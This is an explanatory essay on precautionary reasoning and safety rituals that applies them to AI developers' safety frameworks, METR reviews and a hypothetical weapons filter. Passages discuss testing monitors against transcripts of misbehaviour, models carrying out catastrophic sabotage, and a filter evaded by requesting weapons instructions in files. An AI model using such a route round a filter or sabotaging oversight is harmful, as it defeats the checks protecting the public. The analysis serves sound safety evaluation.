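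That record is limited evidence that the risk was low. Even a model with a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within a year would probably get through its first two months without one. The absence of smaller incidents is more informative, because they should be much more common if the model is dangerous. But we can't tell from either absence whether the safeguards, the training or the model's limited abilities were responsible. To find out, a developer would have to test each one alone, for example by giving its monitoring system transcripts of known misbehaviour and counting how many it catches.

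By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to the commentary on its report, the company was also less confident in its "low" rating for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from models that existed in mid-July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this danger.

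METR's reasons come from outside Anthropic, as part (b) requires, but the public has to take many of them on trust. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the November review, Anthropic supplied extensive private data and then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. METR lists the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where they are relying on its judgement.

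## Fifth step: weigh the cost and the new risks

A household that switches off its electricity at the mains every night to prevent electrical fires is taking a precaution. Such a fire is unlikely, and cutting the current makes it less likely still. But the food in the freezer will thaw, and anyone who gets up in the dark may light a candle. The measure meets all three of Sandin's criteria but is still a bad idea. Whether to take a precaution is a separate judgement, and philosophers and regulators disagree about how to make it.

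### Precautions that create other risks

Critics of precautionary principles often object that caution about one danger leads to carelessness about another. Sandin gives the example of a developing country that restricts pesticides to protect the environment. If the harvest then fails, people may starve. Regulators might also insist that dangerous chemicals be replaced with ones less likely to damage the nerves, then find that some of the replacements are more likely to cause cancer.

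A precaution can also do harm just by being expensive. As Sandin and colleagues explain, richer people tend to be healthier, so a rule that makes people poorer may lead to deaths even if the rule is otherwise harmless. Money spent on a small risk also can't be spent on a bigger one.

The first step requires officials to name the harm. If they have named poisoned rivers, they can more easily notice that they left out famine, but they still have to compare the two. Suppose a solvent damages the nerves of 20 in every 10,000 workers, while its substitute damages the nerves of 5 and causes cancer in another 10. The substitute harms fewer people, but many workers would rather have nerve damage than cancer.

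Sandin and colleagues reply to the critics that the fault lies in considering too little of the problem, which leads to bad decisions under any rule. A cost-benefit analysis of a pesticide will also give the wrong answer if it leaves out nutrition. They concede that talk of precaution may tempt people to focus on one conspicuous threat, and they recommend applying the precautionary principle to precautions themselves. Officials considering the ban should therefore judge how credible the threat of famine is by the same standard of evidence they used for the rivers.

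In *The Limits of Precaution*, Hansson (1997) likewise argues that precaution must be symmetrical, and warns that cautious local decisions can add up to an incautious result overall. For example, if hospitals each hoard a scarce drug as a precaution against an epidemic, they may leave none for the town where it starts.

The risks a safety measure creates and the risks it reduces may differ in size. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Steel examined cases that critics had cited as excessive precaution and found that often there had been no regulation at all. Most of the existing regulations were limited and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing the sweetener saccharin. A possible new risk is worth looking for, but the possibility alone is no reason to assume that it cancels the measure's benefit.

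### Pausing alone

Anthropic made a similar argument about AI in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause. Under its earlier policy, it had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers. It warns that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

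In Sandin's terms, a pause could be a precaution against a catastrophe caused by Anthropic's models without being a precaution against AI catastrophe in general. The distinction is reasonable, and it would be wrong to dismiss the argument merely because it suits the company that makes it.

The trouble is that every competitor can say the same. Suppose there are two developers, each of which believes that it is the more careful one. Each estimates the chance of a catastrophe as follows (the figures are invented):

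| | The other developer pauses | The other developer continues |
|---|---|---|
| We pause | 1% | 6% |
| We continue | 3% | 5% |

Each expects the other to continue, so each compares 6 percent with 5 percent and continues as well. They end up with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe when they could have had 1 percent, although neither miscalculated.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing whatever the other does. The table gives more reason for hope, because a developer that cared only about safety would pause if it could rely on the other to pause, since the risk would then be 1 percent rather than 3 percent. The situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma only if the profits from being the only developer still working matter more to it than the extra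 risk. A developer that sincerely accepts Anthropic's argument should therefore be eager to promise a joint pause and to help work out how each side could check on the other.

Williams and Freund raise further objections. A pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have prompted governments or competitors to act. A report that admits the risk is too high but defends releasing the model anyway will not have the same effect. Other companies may also use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. And if the problem is that no company can safely act alone, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation than it appears to be.

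The change also weakens an incentive. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one original goal was to create "forcing functions", which would make developers work urgently on protections because they could not proceed without them. A company has less to fear from missing a deadline if it can point to its competitors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the abandoned promise as a matter of trust, since people who relied on it now have less reason to rely on the next one.

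Williams and Freund nevertheless think the collective problem is real, and that it is better to admit a promise is unrealistic than to keep it on paper and break it later. Losing the promise worried them less than it worried others, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause and partly because the old policy had always contained an exception.

The argument is more convincing the longer the pause would last. A developer that stops for a year may well lose its influence, but one that stops for a fortnight to repair its security probably won't. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach in July 2026 had forced the company to pause its training. Anyone who rejects a pause because of competition should therefore say how long the pause would last and how far ahead competitors would get.

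### Rules for choosing under uncertainty

If we knew the probability of every outcome, we could multiply each outcome's value by its probability and choose the option with the best total. People who need precautions often don't know these probabilities, so decision theorists have proposed rules that don't require them.

The best-known decision rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It can lead to far too cautious a choice. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another yields 15 or 5. Someone who follows maximin will take the first option and give up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

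Stephen Gardiner therefore recommends maximin only under four conditions, which he adapted from the philosopher John Rawls:

1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities of the outcomes with any confidence.
2. The people deciding care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin excludes have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic.

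Gardiner's everyday example is insurance. A homeowner hardly misses the premium but could not bear to lose the house. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that this is the essence of precaution. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation match our intuitions better, and that nobody can rank them from weak to strong.

Minimax regret takes missed opportunities into account. The regret of a choice is how much worse its outcome is than that of the best choice in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. It requires more information than maximin, because people must judge how much better one outcome is than another, not just which is better.

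### The dying lake

Hansson uses a lake to show that these two rules can conflict. The lake seems to be dying, and nobody fully understands why. People could add a large amount of iron acetate, which would harm land animals that drink the water, though this would be less serious than the death of the lake. Some scientists think that the iron will save the lake, others that the lake will recover anyway, and others that it will die whatever anyone does. Hansson assigns −12 to the death of the lake and −5 to the harm from the iron:

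| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of adding iron | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 |
| Value of doing nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |
| Regret after adding iron | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Regret after doing nothing | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

(The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's table omits the minus sign from the first −5, but its regret figures are correct.)

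Maximin favors doing nothing, because the worst outcome is then −12, compared with −17 if people add the iron. Minimax regret favors adding the iron, because the largest possible regret is then 5, compared with 7 if they do nothing. Hansson defends maximin on the grounds that taking precautions means avoiding the worst outcomes, and the worst one here could come from adding iron. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke (1993) prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits people forgo. Stewart (2021), in *General Cautions about Precaution*, counts both rules as conservative.

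Maximin gives a strange reason for leaving the lake alone, since the decision depends only on the case in which the lake dies regardless and the treatment makes things slightly worse. Even if the iron harmed only a single duck, someone who followed maximin would refuse to try it, because a dead lake and an injured duck are worse than a dead lake alone. Gardiner's conditions avoid this result, because people could not be content with a dead lake as the minimum outcome.

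If people could estimate the probabilities, only the chance that adding iron saves the lake would matter directly. Adding iron costs 5 in every case and gains 12 if it saves the lake, so it is worthwhile on average if that chance is more than 5/12, or about 42 percent. The chance that the lake is doomed matters only because a higher one leaves less probability for the other outcomes.

Two careful people can therefore agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about which act is cautious. One wants to avoid making things worse, and the other wants to avoid losing a lake they could have saved. They can compromise, since *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) shows how to give worst cases extra weight without ignoring other outcomes, but they then have to choose the weight. Stefánsson's proofs in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018) show how hard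 it is to combine a precautionary rule with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

### Reasonable and proportionate measures

Many writers have given up on a formula and instead list things to consider. David Resnik's version of the precautionary principle calls for "reasonable measures" against threats that are plausible and serious. He suggests that a reasonable measure is effective, proportional to the threat, realistic about it, cost-effective, and consistent with how we treat other threats. He does not consider the list complete or every item on it necessary.

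The European Commission set out similar requirements in its 2000 communication on the precautionary principle. Measures should be proportional to the level of protection the authorities have chosen, should not discriminate, and should be consistent with similar measures already in place. Officials should examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, review the measures as the science develops, and be able to make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence.

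Steel also divides proportionality into consistency and efficiency, but he uses "consistency" differently from the Commission. The Commission means that officials should treat similar cases alike, so they should not ban one pesticide and permit another that is equally suspect, while Steel means that a rule should not contradict itself. Suppose a rule requires action whenever there is any scientific evidence of a serious threat. If there is some evidence that a pesticide will poison rivers and some that a ban will cause famine, the rule both requires the ban and forbids it. Steel would demand stronger evidence, but only enough to remove the contradiction. If the evidence for poisoned rivers is much better than the evidence for famine, the stricter rule will require the ban and no longer forbid it. If both threats are equally well supported, a higher standard will not separate them, and officials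 will have to compare the harms directly.

Efficiency means choosing the cheapest of the measures that pass. This is easy to accept as long as they all provide the protection people wanted. If a cheaper measure provides less, someone has to decide whether the saving is worth the lost protection.

### Sweden's pandemic policy

In early 2020 nobody knew how contagious or deadly COVID-19 was, how well a lockdown would work, or what other effects it would have. Sweden relied largely on recommendations and personal responsibility, while its neighbours and many other countries quickly banned travellers from entering or imposed some form of lockdown. Swedish law called for measures based on "science and proven experience", which was hard to obtain for a new disease.

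Sweden's official inquiry, the Corona Commission, concluded in 2022 that the country had done too little, too late. It recommended adding the precautionary principle, which it took to mean that acting is better than waiting for better data, to Sweden's principles for managing crises. It said Sweden should have considered stricter measures early on, such as temporarily closing restaurants and shopping centres or banning entry to the country.

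But the inquiry was not convinced that long or repeated lockdowns were necessary. Many countries that used them had fared worse than Sweden. The inquiry also thought lockdowns restricted freedom too much and would be hard to sustain. Other governments had introduced lockdowns in the name of precaution. Both sides could cite the precautionary principle as a reason to act early, but it didn't specify how far they should go.

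The death toll doesn't settle the argument either. Sweden had lower excess mortality than most European countries but did worse than its Nordic neighbours, so the verdict depends partly on which comparison is fairest. Officials in March 2020 had none of these figures anyway.

They did know they would learn more within weeks. Economists assign extra value, called quasi-option value, to choices that people can reverse once they know more. A government can lift an entry ban after a month, but it can't bring back people who have died. That favours acting early, though some effects of restrictions, such as a bankrupt restaurant or a lost year of school, are also hard to undo. Short measures with a fixed review date are therefore easier to defend than waiting or an indefinite lockdown.

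### What the weapons filter costs

In the invented example from the previous step, the developer's filter reduced the yearly risk of a biological attack from 10 in 10,000 to 7 in 10,000. To find out whether this is worth the cost, suppose that the filter has three main drawbacks, and that society is willing to pay $10 million to prevent one death:

| Drawback | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Computers and staff | $25 million |
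| 6 million harmless requests blocked, each wasting a minute of someone's time at $50 an hour | $5 million |
| Slower medical research, leading to three extra deaths | $30 million |
| Total | $60 million |

If each attack killed 1,000 people, the minimum for the stated harm, the filter would not be worth this expense. Reducing the chance of such an attack by 3 in 10,000 prevents an average of 0.3 deaths a year, worth $3 million. The filter breaks even if attacks kill 20,000 people on average, because it then prevents six deaths a year. The average could easily be higher, since a contagious disease might kill millions. If one attack in 40 killed a million people, the average would be at least 25,000.

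The developer should therefore publish its assumption about the size of an attack, which matters more here than small improvements in the filter's accuracy. It should also say whom the filter harms. Patients waiting for a new drug might reasonably object to a calculation that counts their deaths only as part of a total. And if frustrated biologists move to a competitor with weaker safeguards, the filter will have, on a smaller scale, the effect that Anthropic fears from a pause.

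The developer could avoid some of these costs. It could let biologists use the model without the filter after checking who they are, although an attacker might then steal a biologist's account. Or it could use a simpler filter that stops 85 percent of the people who depend on the model, instead of 90 percent, and costs $20 million a year less to run. The simpler filter would reduce the risk by about 2.8 in 10,000 instead of 3. If the other costs stayed the same, it would be the better choice unless the average attack killed more than 120,000 people.

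The developer might prefer to avoid these guesses by using a rule that needs no probabilities. Minimax regret favours the filter, because failing to stop a preventable massacre would be far worse than wasting $60 million. Maximin counts against any filter that costs money and might fail, just as it would count against buying gloves to handle a dangerous chemical, because in the worst case the protection fails and the money has been spent too.

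## How a working precaution turns into a ritual

The historian Elting Morison told a story, possibly apocryphal, about British gunners early in the Second World War, whose guns were towed by trucks. A moment before each shot, two of the crew stopped work and stood to attention until the gun had fired. Nobody could explain this until an old artillery colonel watched a film of the drill and realised that it was left over from when crews had to hold the horses that pulled the guns.

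Holding the horses was once a real precaution, because horses that bolt at the noise can trample people. It later became a ritual, although nobody had changed the procedure.

### Three ways to fail

Critics often dispute whether a measure meets one of the criteria for a precaution without saying which one, and Sandin suggests that both sides would benefit from identifying it. Identifying the criterion also helps when a measure has become a ritual, because the way to fix the measure depends on which criterion it fails to meet.

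The dancing worker is sincere, but he has never met part (b) of the good-reasons criterion. Evidence might persuade him to stop dancing, since gloves would give him what he wants from the dance.

A measure kept up for appearance fails the intention criterion. Suppose a factory owner keeps fire buckets by the entrance only because inspectors like to see them. While the buckets are full of sand, they may put out a fire. But the owner has no reason to refill them, and once they are empty they are also a ritual measure. Telling the owner that they are empty will achieve little unless someone also tells the inspector.

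The gunners' drill met every criterion until conditions changed. An outdated measure can fail any part of the good-reasons criterion, depending on what changed. Once the horses were gone, there was no reason to think they might bolt, so the drill failed part (a). A burglar alarm fails part (b) once thieves learn to jam it. If a river that used to flood once in 50 years now floods almost every spring, the sandbags fail part (c), though they may still be useful. Outdated measures are hard to spot because the people in charge often have excellent evidence for them from before conditions changed.

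### Why organisations keep measures that do nothing

A company may lose legitimacy by dropping a safety measure, even if the measure protects nobody. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that many formal structures, such as departments and official procedures, reflect what society expects of an organisation rather than what its work requires. Adopting these structures brings legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival. To keep these benefits without disrupting their work, organisations maintain the structures but don't let them govern the work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. For example, a hospital that needs a fire plan to get insurance may have one that no nurse has read. This can happen without bad faith, because the manager who wrote the plan may assume that the nurses know it.

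Inspection may not reveal the gap, because inspectors can also lose contact with the work. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power describes how auditors increasingly examine an organisation's system of controls instead of what the organisation does. This is cheaper than watching everybody work, but an auditor may learn only that the right people signed the required forms.

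Something like this happened in Australia in 2009, when the government paid for insulation in private homes. Rae and Alexander (2017) recount in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* that auditors, who were looking for fraud, initially inspected less than 1 percent of the installations and relied mainly on paperwork. This may have been a reasonable precaution against fraud, but it did not address the risk of electrocution. Four people died on these projects between October 2009 and February 2010. All the deaths involved untrained and poorly supervised young installers, and two were electrocutions caused by using metal staples with foil insulation.

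The scheme's managers also drew up a list of risks when they expected a few large contractors to do the work and train the installers. The government then decided to pay homeowners directly, so they could hire any small firm. This removed the contractors who were supposed to train the installers, but the managers did not update the list.

The sociologist Lee Clarke calls plans that never had a chance of working "fantasy documents". His book *Mission Improbable* (1999) studies plans for disasters that nobody knows how to manage, such as a nuclear war or an enormous oil spill. Planners often assume that a disaster will resemble smaller events they have handled before. Alaska's oil industry had a plan for a large tanker spill, but when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, the barge the plan depended on was not ready, and crews recovered only a small part of the oil. A plan like this can do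 harm if it persuades regulators to allow the activity it is supposed to make safe.

Part of the difficulty is that safety is hard to see. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish the activities organisations carry out to manage safety from the prevention of injury. It is extremely difficult to show that a particular meeting prevented an injury but easy to show that the meeting took place, so evidence of activity replaces evidence of safety. They conclude that safety work is primarily a performance, though it may also prevent injuries. The people who do it may not know which injuries it should prevent. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals often could not state an objective for their tasks, so they would have had trouble filling in the second line of the form in the first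 step.

### Checks that cannot find a problem

A check can also create confidence without providing information. Rae and Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for when an activity makes people more confident of safety than its ability to reveal real problems justifies.

In January 2013, batteries failed on two Boeing 787 airliners, and one of the batteries caught fire. The manufacturer had scanned every battery for stray debris and wrinkles in the cells, and had rejected less than 1 percent. Investigators found that the scanner's resolution was too low to show either fault. They also took apart other batteries already in service and found numerous defects.

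The crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig explained away the results of a safety test. In April 2010 they lowered the pressure in the drill pipe to find out whether cement had sealed the well. If the cement had sealed it, the pressure should have stayed low, but it rose each time. The crew attributed this to a "bladder effect" that nobody had heard of, then repeated the test on a different pipe. The pressure there stayed low, so they accepted the seal, even though the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. The well blew out and 11 people died.

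These two failures need different remedies. The battery maker could have put a wrinkled cell through the scanner to see whether anyone noticed. That would not have helped on the rig, where the crew could see the pressure rising. They needed to decide in advance what would count as a failure, and someone needed the authority to stop work if one occurred.

Rae and Alexander suggest that several conditions make blind checks more likely. People may already be convinced that the system is safe, or may want the check only to satisfy a regulator. It may also be too late or too expensive to fix any problems the check finds. These explanations are plausible, but Rae and Alexander drew them with hindsight from four notorious failures and present them as cautious hypotheses. They also think the same conditions exist in many organisations that work with dangerous systems, so finding them is a reason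 to test a check but doesn't prove that it is blind.

### The surgical checklist

Surgery offers unusually good evidence about how a measure can work in one place and apparently do little in another, because many hospitals have adopted the same measure and hospitals count deaths. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm who the patient is and where to operate, introduce themselves by name, check that the patient has had any antibiotics needed, and count the sponges.

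Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, studied the introduction of a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to a rural district of Tanzania. Local researchers recorded patient outcomes before and after. The striking results led hospitals around the world to adopt the checklist, and from July 2010 Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, then compared a three-month period before each hospital adopted the checklist with one that began three months afterwards.

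| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 pilot sites | 101, nearly all that perform surgery in the province |
| Size | 3,733 patients before, 3,955 after | 109,341 procedures before, 106,370 after |
| Deaths | Fell from 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% before, 0.65% after (not statistically significant) |
| Complications | Fell from 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% before, 3.82% after (not statistically significant) |

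Ontario's rates were lower from the start partly because about 60 percent of the procedures were day surgery, including many eye operations, which patients almost always survive.

One explanation for the difference is that the first study overestimated the benefit. It had no control group, so something else may have changed at the same time, and people may work more carefully when they know researchers are studying them. Haynes and colleagues found that the results did not depend on whether an observer was in the room, but staff could have known about the study even without an observer present.

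The drop in complications at one hospital is particularly hard to explain. In 94 percent of operations, its teams already carried out all six safety steps that the researchers tracked, and that rate did not change. Yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. Perhaps talking to each other helped the teams in ways that the six steps did not capture, or perhaps complications would have fallen without the checklist.

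The other main explanation is that many teams in Ontario ticked the boxes on the checklist without doing the checks. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98 percent of operations after June 2010, but nobody verified this independently. The surgeon Atul Gawande, who helped develop the checklist, compares this to testing a drug without knowing whether the patients took it. He reports that British hospitals also claimed almost universal use, but that observers saw teams follow the critical elements in only 9 percent of cases.

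*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* compares video recordings of 45 gynaecological operations with the patients' records. According to the records, teams completed 89 percent of the checklist items, but the recordings showed that they completed 47 percent. The teams paused for the first two stages of the checklist in every operation, so a hospital that checked only for the pause would have recorded full compliance with those stages.

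Gawande also objects that the Ontario study was too small to detect a modest benefit. Urbach and colleagues reply in their paper that more than 200,000 procedures were enough to detect the large effects that earlier studies had reported. Both are right, because the Ontario estimate was a 9 percent reduction in the odds of death, with a plausible range from a 20 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase. That range excludes anything like the halving in the first study but includes reductions large enough to be useful. If the fall in the death rate from 0.71 to 0.65 percent was real and due to the checklist, it saved about 64 lives in three months, which would justify a few minutes' conversation before each operation.

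Later evidence has not settled the matter. In *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, a 2019 debate, Urbach and Justin Dimick point out that the only published randomised trial took place in just two hospitals. It found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths, and it left out patients whose teams had not followed the checklist. Haynes and Gawande cite Scotland, where deaths after surgery fell by more than a third during a carefully supported programme that included the checklist, while deaths among patients who did not have operations showed no similar change. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22 percent in hospitals that completed a training programme, but not in the state as a whole.

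The South Carolina figures suggest that training matters, but hospitals that finish a voluntary programme may have been improving anyway. Comparisons between individual operations have a similar problem. A Dutch hospital found that patients were much less likely to die if their team had completed the whole checklist, but a team has less time for the checklist when a patient is bleeding to death.

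The hospitals that adopted the checklist in 2010 had good reasons to think it would help, so adopting it was a precaution. But their evidence was about teams that stopped and talked. It gave no reason to think that having a nurse tick the boxes while the surgeon scrubbed would help, even if the completed form looked the same.

### What ritual can do

Some measures that look like rituals work. Japanese train drivers point at each signal and say aloud what it shows, even when they are alone in the cab. In a 1994 experiment by Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute, pointing and calling reduced mistakes on a simple task by almost 85 percent. The gesture makes drivers look at a signal they might otherwise pass without noticing.

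The checklist may work partly in the same way. Introductions do not directly prevent infection, but a junior nurse who has already spoken once may find it easier to say that the surgeon is about to operate on the wrong knee. Even Urbach and Dimick, who doubt that the checklist saves many lives, want hospitals to keep using it because it improves teamwork.

Rehearsing for a danger can protect people even when the danger is absent. A fire drill can be a precaution against people failing to find the exit, though not against fire itself, because it doesn't make a fire less likely. But if the drill always uses the main staircase, and a fire is most likely to start there, people may learn the wrong route.

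Public assurance is the most doubtful defence, because feeling safe usually has no effect on the danger. It does help when fear contributes to the harm. A sound bank can fail if enough customers fear that it will and withdraw their money at once. A government guarantee of their deposits gives them less reason to withdraw, so it is a precaution against a bank run. The dance may reassure workers just as effectively, but feeling calm doesn't keep solvent out of their blood, and a worker who feels protected may not bother with gloves.

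Assurance can protect the organisation itself. Rae and Provan argue that an organisation that did no safety work could not convince outsiders that it was doing enough, and so could not operate. A safety ceremony may therefore be a company's precaution against losing its licence, just as the janitor's extinguisher protected her job. This purpose is legitimate, but the company should not present the ceremony as protection for its workers.

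Anyone defending a ritual as a safety measure has to name a harm and explain how the ritual helps prevent it. Suppose 40 workers danced at the gates every morning while a nurse watched them for unsteadiness, an early sign of solvent poisoning. The gathering would then be a precaution against people working while ill. But the nurse could make the same check at a roll call, so the dance itself would be useful only if workers wouldn't turn up for a roll call.

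### Four warning signs

A safety measure that has become a ritual usually shows signs that outsiders can look for. None is conclusive, because each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | How to check | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No result could change a decision | Ask which result would stop or delay the work, and when one last did | The measure blocks the harm directly and is not meant to inform anyone |
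| Nobody can name its last catch | Plant a harmless fault and see whether anyone finds it | The harm is rare |
| People count completions instead of effects | Watch the work and compare it with the records | The effect is too rare or slow to measure |
| It has no review date | List the conditions its designers assumed, and check which still hold | The conditions hardly ever change |

A seat belt shows two of these signs, since nobody reads a result from it and most drivers can't name an accident in which it saved them. It is still a precaution, because engineers have tested it in thousands of crashes. The signs are more worrying for checks and filters, which are supposed to find things regularly.

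Planting faults is often the most informative check. At airports, for example, a computer sometimes adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag. If security staff miss it, their supervisors learn something they would not have learned from a year of uneventful shifts. But staff may become better at spotting the planted images than real weapons, so supervisors need to keep changing the images.

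A review date helps only if the review can end in a change. The gunners could have reviewed their drill every year and confirmed each time that both men stood in the right place. In a useful review, people start from the harm the measure is meant to prevent and work out how it could happen now.

### The weapons filter two models later

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical weapons filter has replaced its chat model twice but kept the filter. The first model only wrote answers for users to read. The newest can also write programs, save files and pass work to other copies of itself, but the filter still checks only the text on the user's screen. Someone could ask for weapons instructions in a file, which the filter does not check.

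The company's safety report gives no sign of this. According to the report, the filter checked 99.99 percent of answers and passed its test of 300 dangerous requests for the third time. The first figure measures only how many checks were completed. The test result is almost as uninformative, because the newest model refuses 297 of the 300 requests by itself, so only three now test the filter. The sales team has already announced the release date, and nobody has said what would happen if the filter failed. The staff remember a real catch from the first model, but nearly everything they have examined since came from legitimate biologists, and nobody has set a date for a review.

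Real tests of AI models have become outdated almost as quickly. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had become too capable for the quick tests of biological knowledge described in the third step, and the company at least said so publicly. A developer that kept publishing the scores as reassurance, when no likely score would change its plans, would be performing a ritual. METR's proposal to run laboratory trials about twice a year would give the evidence something like a review date.

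The developer could find out within a few days whether the filter still works. It could feed dangerous answers directly to the filter, so that the model's refusals don't hide the filter's mistakes, and put some of the same answers in files. Suppose the filter catches 270 of 300 answers on the screen and none in the files. It is then still a precaution against people who read their answers on the screen, but not against people who ask for a file. The developer's response to this result would help to reveal whether the filter was merely outdated or had become a measure for show.

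The effect formula from the fourth step reveals a less obvious problem. With the first model, the filter reduced the yearly risk of an attack from 10 in 10,000 to 7. Suppose the newest model is more helpful, so the risk from people who depend on it has doubled from 5 to 10 in 10,000, and the total without the filter is 15. If half of them now use files, the filter stops 45 percent of them instead of 90, and a third of those it stops still find help elsewhere:

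10 in 10,000 × 0.45 × 2/3 = 3 in 10,000

The developer could truthfully announce that the filter reduces the risk by the same amount as it did two models ago, even though the remaining risk would have risen from 7 to 12 in 10,000.

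## Reading an AI developer's safety framework

A safety framework is a plan for precautions, much like a hotel's fire plan. The hotel may have a sensible rule that a guard checks every exit at midnight, but a reader can't tell from the plan whether the guard does so. A reader can still spot a rule that would give little protection even if everyone followed it, such as one that only requires the guard to "consider" checking the exits.

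xAI, which develops the Grok models, has given examples of both problems. As Stelling, Murray and colleagues point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the company promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. The promise was good but the practice failed. xAI also promised in February 2025 to have outsiders test its safeguards. By August it had replaced this with a statement that it "may" show outsiders unredacted versions of its publications, so there was no longer a promise to break.

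Most clauses have a trigger, a measure and an exception. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can help a novice build a weapon, the developer will filter the model's answers unless the chief executive considers the risk acceptable. The trigger usually shows which harm the developer has in mind and how credible it considers the danger. The measure is the part that needs evidence and costs money. The exception is often the best clue to the developer's intentions, because it shows what the developer is prepared to put ahead of safety.

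### Anthropic's promise about weapons filters

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026 and contains four capability thresholds. A model crosses them if it can:

- significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use known chemical or biological weapons
- replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones
- carry out sabotage, in a position of trust, that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely
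- automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams.

For the first threshold, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" its existing protections. These include filters at least as robust as its original Constitutional Classifiers, described in the fourth step. We can apply the questions from the five steps to this promise.

The harm is an attack with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples of catastrophic risks. It gives no figure, so readers could disagree about whether an attack that killed 1,000 people would count. It is more precise about new weapons, where it means events at least comparable to COVID-19.

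The wording is a fairly good sign that Anthropic intends to keep these protections. It writes that it "will" keep them, and its only reservation is that it can't guarantee success against attackers who keep adapting. It also promises to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it describes. The danger is credible but an attack is far from certain, for the reasons given in the third step.

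Evidence that the measure works is easier to check for this clause than for most, because a tester could run the same attacks against the old filter and the new one. But the standard is fixed while attackers improve, so a filter could remain as robust as the original and still stop fewer people every year. Anthropic therefore also promises to keep looking for new ways around its filters, partly by paying outsiders who find them.

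Anthropic allows exemptions for trusted users, which should help the vaccine researcher whose questions the filter blocks. It also promises to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks, but that judgement doesn't cover whether a particular filter is worth its drawbacks.

The clause does well as written, but a reader should also ask whether the filters are running, because Anthropic found an eleven-month gap in its filters.

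### Plans and recommendations

For each threshold, Anthropic lists the measures it plans to take itself and those it recommends for the whole industry. It expects to carry out its own plans whatever other companies do, but it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own, for the competitive reasons discussed in the fifth step.

The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it plans to do itself is easiest to see for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic is concerned about a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, which could use a model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. It recommends safeguards that would probably stop even teams like this from misusing or stealing a model. This would require security at roughly the fourth of five levels on a scale devised by RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic itself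 plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early.

Anthropic adds that it expects to meet its own recommendation for known weapons, but it does not say the same about new ones. The plan may therefore be a precaution against a small group with little money, but Anthropic has not yet made the case that it would stop a well-funded one. Readers can at least see this gap because Anthropic publishes both columns.

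Anthropic's plan for misaligned models is mainly to describe in regular Risk Reports what the models can do, how they behave and how they are monitored. It again expects to meet its own recommendation, which calls for a strong argument that the models will not carry out catastrophic sabotage. But a report can help stop sabotage only if someone reads it and can make the company change course. To learn what the safeguards are, readers have to consult the reports themselves, which METR has reviewed.

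The threshold for automated research is the most exact. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the speed of progress. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, a year at double speed would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), because it would contain two normal years of progress.

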